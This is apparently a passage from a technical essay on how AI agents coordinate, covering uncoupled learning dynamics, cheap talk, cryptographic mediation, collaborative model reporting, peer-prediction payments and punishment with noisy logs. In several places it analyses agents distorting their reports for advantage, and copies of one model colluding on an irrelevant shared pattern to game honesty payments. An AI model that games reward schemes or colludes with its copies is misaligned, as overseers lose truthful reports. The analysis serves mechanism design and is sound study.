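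The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, or even that the frequencies will settle on one correlated equilibrium, since they can keep moving within or near the set of such equilibria. It also applies only to averages over a long history, so the actions on a particular day may not be an equilibrium of any kind. In a closely related procedure, expected regret after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

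Regret is also calculated as if the others would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. An agent that cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will regret it every time, even if its cooperation persuades the other agent to cooperate.

### Why Nash equilibrium is harder to guarantee

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently. Agents that all react to the same history have no reason to end up acting independently, so one would not expect regret matching to find Nash equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that this difficulty affects a much larger class of rules. They call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments to its strategy can depend on what the other players do but not on their payoffs. No uncoupled process of the kind they study,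 in which strategies change smoothly over time in response to current strategies, guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game.

One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players each choose one of two actions. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Each gets 1 for succeeding. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time.

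If the third player's payoff for one of its two ways of succeeding rises to 1.1, the first player must choose one of its actions with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, in the new equilibrium to make the third player indifferent. The first player's own payoffs have not changed, and the other two players still choose each of their actions with probability one half.

Put the first player at 0.524 and the others at 0.5. In the new game this is the equilibrium, so a process that converges must leave the first player where it is. In the old game the first player ought to move back to 0.5. But an uncoupled rule can't distinguish the two games, because the first player's payoffs and everyone's behaviour are the same in both. The first player therefore stays at 0.524 in the old game too. The same argument applies to the other players, so none of them corrects its own departures from equilibrium.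 If fⁱ is the rate at which player i changes its probability xⁱ, then at the equilibrium

∂f¹/∂x¹ + ∂f²/∂x² + ∂f³/∂x³ = 0.

This sum would be negative if the equilibrium were stable in the way their definition of convergence requires. It is not negative, so some small departures from the equilibrium grow.

This contrasts oddly with Aumann and Brandenburger's result in the first section that rational players are in a Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and what the others are choosing. An uncoupled process gives each player exactly that information but may not lead them to equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a law of conservation of coordination: some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the process that leads to it.

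Despite this result, uncoupled processes do converge for some families of games, such as two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* also shows that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists. For example, each truck agent could repeat its road if neither truck changed roads between the last two mornings and its own road was a best response, and otherwise pick a road at random. After a mismatch, this rule leads to north–north and south–south with equal probability, which is much better than the outcome of regret matching. But the rule finds equilibria by chance, and with twenty agents and two actions each, a given combination comes up about once in a million rounds of random choices.

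### Conversation in place of a mediator

Agents that can talk don't have to wait for a history to build up. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be verified. Two agents can use it to toss a fair coin. Each sends a 0 or a 1 at the same moment, and the first agent goes ahead in Chicken if the sum is even. An agent that picks its number at random knows the result is fair, whatever the other does. If the messages can't be simultaneous, each agent can first send its number in a sealed form that it can't alter, and open it once both have arrived.

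This reproduces the public signal and its average payoff of 4.5, but two agents with unlimited computing power can't reproduce the four-card deck through conversation. Both have seen every message, so once the conversation ends, whatever one agent keeps private is independent of what the other keeps private. Their choices are then independent too and must form a Nash equilibrium, so the conversation can only determine which one. In Chicken, this means that if the agents' average payoffs are equal, they can be at most 14/3 each.

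Extra players remove the limit. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players can reproduce essentially any correlated equilibrium by talking, if they can send private messages and publicly check earlier ones when somebody suspects cheating. Roughly speaking, the players scramble one another's instructions so that each can read only their own.

With only two players, encryption can do the scrambling. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin published a protocol for this in 2000. For the four-card deck it works roughly as follows:

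1. The first agent shuffles the four cards, encrypts both halves of each and sends them to the second.
2. The second agent picks a card. It changes the encryption so that the first won't recognise the card, and adds a secret number to its own half.
3. The first agent decrypts both halves. It reads its own instruction, but the other half is masked by the secret number. It sends that half back.
4. The second agent subtracts its secret number and reads its own instruction.

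Each agent also has to prove that it followed the steps, and cryptography lets it do so without revealing its secrets. The guarantee holds only if neither agent has enough computing power to break the encryption.

The first agent learns its instruction before the second does, so it might quit after reading "give way". The second can discourage this by going ahead whenever the exchange breaks off, which leaves the first with at most 2, compared with the 14/3 it expects if it finishes. But on a channel that loses messages, the second can't tell whether the first quit or a message was lost.

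Both methods replace the mediator's private messages, but somebody still has to propose the deck of four cards with those instructions, and the agents must agree on the game well enough to accept it.

### Reporting and combining models

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a way for agents to construct a game they can both use. Each agent reports its private model of the situation. If the reports are close enough, the agents combine them into one model and follow an agreed solution to it. If not, they do what they would have done without the procedure.

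Clifton's illustration is a noisy game of Chicken in which each agent sees the true payoffs with a random error, as two companies might if they estimated a model from data in different ways. By default, an agent plays its part in whichever equilibrium has the higher total payoff in its own version of the game. If its error εᵢ is positive, the first agent goes ahead in that equilibrium, and if εᵢ is negative, the second does. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so both agents go ahead a quarter of the time and both give way another quarter of the time. These equilibrium mismatches come entirely from small differences between two reasonable models.

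When the agents report, each can distort one number in its own favour, namely the first agent's payoff for going ahead alone. The first agent raises it and the second lowers it. Writing δᵢ for the distortion, the agents accept each other's reports only if

|ε₁ + δ₁ − ε₂ − δ₂| < 8σ,

where σ sets the scale of the noise. They then average the two reported games and play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the result. Both are now using the same game, so they never collide after accepting.

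The refusals are meant to discourage lying, because a report far from an agent's own model is evidence of distortion. Clifton treats the choice of distortion as a game between the developers and simulates it with 1,000 runs, setting σ to 0.5 and allowing each side four levels of distortion from 0 to σ. The simulated game had one Nash equilibrium. Clifton concludes that under this simple scheme the agents must sometimes fail to agree on a model, because refusing keeps the reports honest.

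The cutoff of 8σ, which Clifton says he found by trial and error, is very loose for that purpose. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two honest agents would refuse each other about once in 65 million games. Even if both distorted by σ in opposite directions, they would refuse about once in 90,000. If only the first agent distorted by σ, it would get its preferred equilibrium about 76 per cent of the time instead of half, so lying would be well worth it. If both lied by the same amount, the lies would cancel out.

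A stricter cutoff would catch more lies but also turn away more honest agents. At 2σ, honest pairs would refuse about 16 per cent of the time, and pairs in which one side distorted by σ would refuse about 26 per cent of the time. A refusal also returns the agents to their default behaviour when their models are furthest apart, which is when that behaviour is most likely to fail. In practice, Clifton would set the cutoff through training, along with the rest of the policy.

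Agents may have a reason to misreport even when they want the same things. The two dispatch agents that read the same road report put the probability of an open bridge at 0.9 and about 0.69. Their average is 0.796, just below the 0.8 they need to go north, so they agree to go south. If the first agent reports 0.91 instead, the average rises above 0.8 and both go north, which the first agent believes is better for everyone.

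To use the method outside such examples, developers would need a way to get an explicit model out of an agent whose beliefs are implicit in a neural network. They would also have to decide how agents combine their models and which solutions the agents accept. Clifton suggests extracting models with interpretability tools and testing different reporting policies in a simulator. He also warns that this kind of training could encourage an agent to maximise a utility function in situations where its developer doesn't want it to.

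A shared model can still be wrong, and its equilibrium can still involve conflict. In Clifton's example, two agents both underestimate the risk of falsely detecting a nuclear launch. They could agree to keep their weapons on sensitive triggers, believing that nobody will ever use them. The developers also still have to coordinate on the method itself. This is another game with many equilibria, and Clifton's analysis of it assumes that the developers share a prior over the situations their agents will face.

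In his earlier proposal on priors, the agents adopt whichever credence best fits their shared data under a loss function (a measure of misfit) that the developers chose in advance. The agents make no private reports, so neither can change the result by lying about its beliefs, but each must set aside evidence that only it has seen. The choice of loss function can decide the outcome. In the earlier example of fifty refused threats, average squared error gave a credence of 0.2, but average absolute error would give 0 because most of the threats were empty. A target with a credence of 0 would refuse every threat. Developers who can foresee which kind of agent they will deploy therefore have a reason to argue for the loss function that suits it.

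### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Agents can't fit a credence to shared data if each observes something different and nobody can check their reports. Peer prediction, a family of payment schemes for this case, pays an agent according to how its report compares with another agent's report about the same thing.

Suppose two agents inspect a large number of bridges. Nine in ten are open, each inspection is right 80 per cent of the time, and the agents make independent mistakes. The simplest scheme pays an agent 1 if the two reports on a bridge agree and nothing otherwise. A better one, based on work by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, also subtracts 1 if the agent's report on that bridge agrees with the other's report on a different bridge. The table gives the expected payment if the other agent is honest:

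| Payment rule | Agent saw | Reports "open" | Reports "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | Open | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Agreement only | Closed | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | Open | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | Closed | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Under the first rule, an agent that saw a closed bridge should report it as open. Most bridges are open, so its inspection was probably mistaken, and the other agent probably saw the bridge as open. Honest reporting therefore isn't an equilibrium. If both agents always report "open", they always agree and receive the full payment of 1, so the scheme pays most for reports that contain no information.

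The second rule fixes both problems. An agent now does best by reporting honestly if the other does, and honest agents get about 0.065 per bridge on average. Agents that always report "open" get 1 − 1 = 0. Always reporting "open" is still an equilibrium, because an agent can't gain from honesty when the other's report is always the same, but agents no longer get more from it than from honesty. Agents that both consistently report the opposite of what they saw also get 0.065, so whoever reads the reports needs some other reason to think that "open" means open.

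An earlier version, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, uses one agent's report to predict the other's and pays according to how accurate the prediction is. To make that prediction, the operator must know the agents' common prior. The rule that subtracts chance agreement doesn't require a common prior. Under that rule, an agent will report honestly if, when it sees a closed bridge, it thinks the other agent is more likely to report that bridge closed than a different one. Two agents can both think this and still disagree about how many bridges are closed. But an agent that is certain every bridge is open expects a payment of zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to reveal evidence against its belief.

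The payments also reward any shared pattern, even one unrelated to the facts. Suppose two copies of one model both report a bridge as open if its identification number is even. They always agree about the same bridge and agree about different bridges half the time, so they get 1 − ½ = 0.5, nearly eight times what honest inspectors earn. The copies in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments based their choices on irrelevant identifiers without being paid to. If developers used such payments as rewards in training, they would have to prevent the agents from finding shared features that are easier to report than the truth.

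### Punishment when the agents dispute what happened

In repeated games, players can replace a court by punishing each other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets −5. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. With a discount factor of δ, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting is worth 5 once and nothing afterwards, so both cooperate if δ is at least 0.4. This works only if both agents can see whether a defection took place.

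Errors are tolerable if both agents see the same ones. Suppose the agents share a log that catches every real defection but also wrongly records one in 4 per cent of the rounds in which both cooperated. Permanent punishment would end cooperation after 25 rounds on average. If the agents instead both defect for one round after each recorded defection and then cooperate again, they lose about one round in 26, for an average payoff of about 2.88. With δ at 0.9, this punishment still deters defection. Following the rule yields about 29.0 in discounted payoffs, while defecting once and then returning to the rule yields about 28.5.

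If each agent instead has its own log, which makes the same kind of mistake in 2 per cent of rounds, one of the two logs is wrong about as often as the shared log was. When the first agent's log wrongly records a defection, the first agent defects for one round as punishment. The second agent's log contains no defection to justify this, so the second agent treats the punishment as a violation and defects in the next round. By then the first agent is cooperating again, and it sees another unprovoked defection. They take turns punishing each other, each getting 5 and −5 alternately, for an average of 0. Another such mistake can leave both defecting permanently.

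With private logs, the agents no longer agree about when a violation has occurred, even though these logs are no less accurate overall than the shared one. The shared log makes even a false accusation common knowledge, so both agents know that a punishment is under way and when it will end.

If the errors are random, agents can avoid most of these feuds by being slower to punish. Suppose two firms have agreed to send their trucks north whenever the bridge is open, and honest differences in how they read road reports cause a dispute on 10 per cent of mornings. An agent could ignore individual disputes and punish only if there were 17 or more in a hundred mornings. An honest partner would then be punished in about 2 per cent of hundred-morning periods. But a partner that broke the agreement on five extra mornings would escape punishment about three times in four.

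Patience helps less when the agents disagree about what counts as a violation. In the earlier game of Chicken, the agent that wanted to take turns and the agent that wanted equal payoffs each saw the other break the rules repeatedly. More observations would have made each more confident that the other was cheating. The same can happen when agents disagree about facts. If one agent's prior makes it stay south after road reports that send the other north, it will regularly break the agreement while acting honestly, and punishment can't give it a reason to change its prior.

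Developers could replace threats with deposits. Each firm could deposit the fine of 3 from the first section with a program that pays out automatically, so neither has to retaliate. Like a referee, the program would still need a way to determine whether the bridge was open. If it relied on the agents' reports, any payment for honesty would have to exceed the deposit that an agent could save by reporting falsely.
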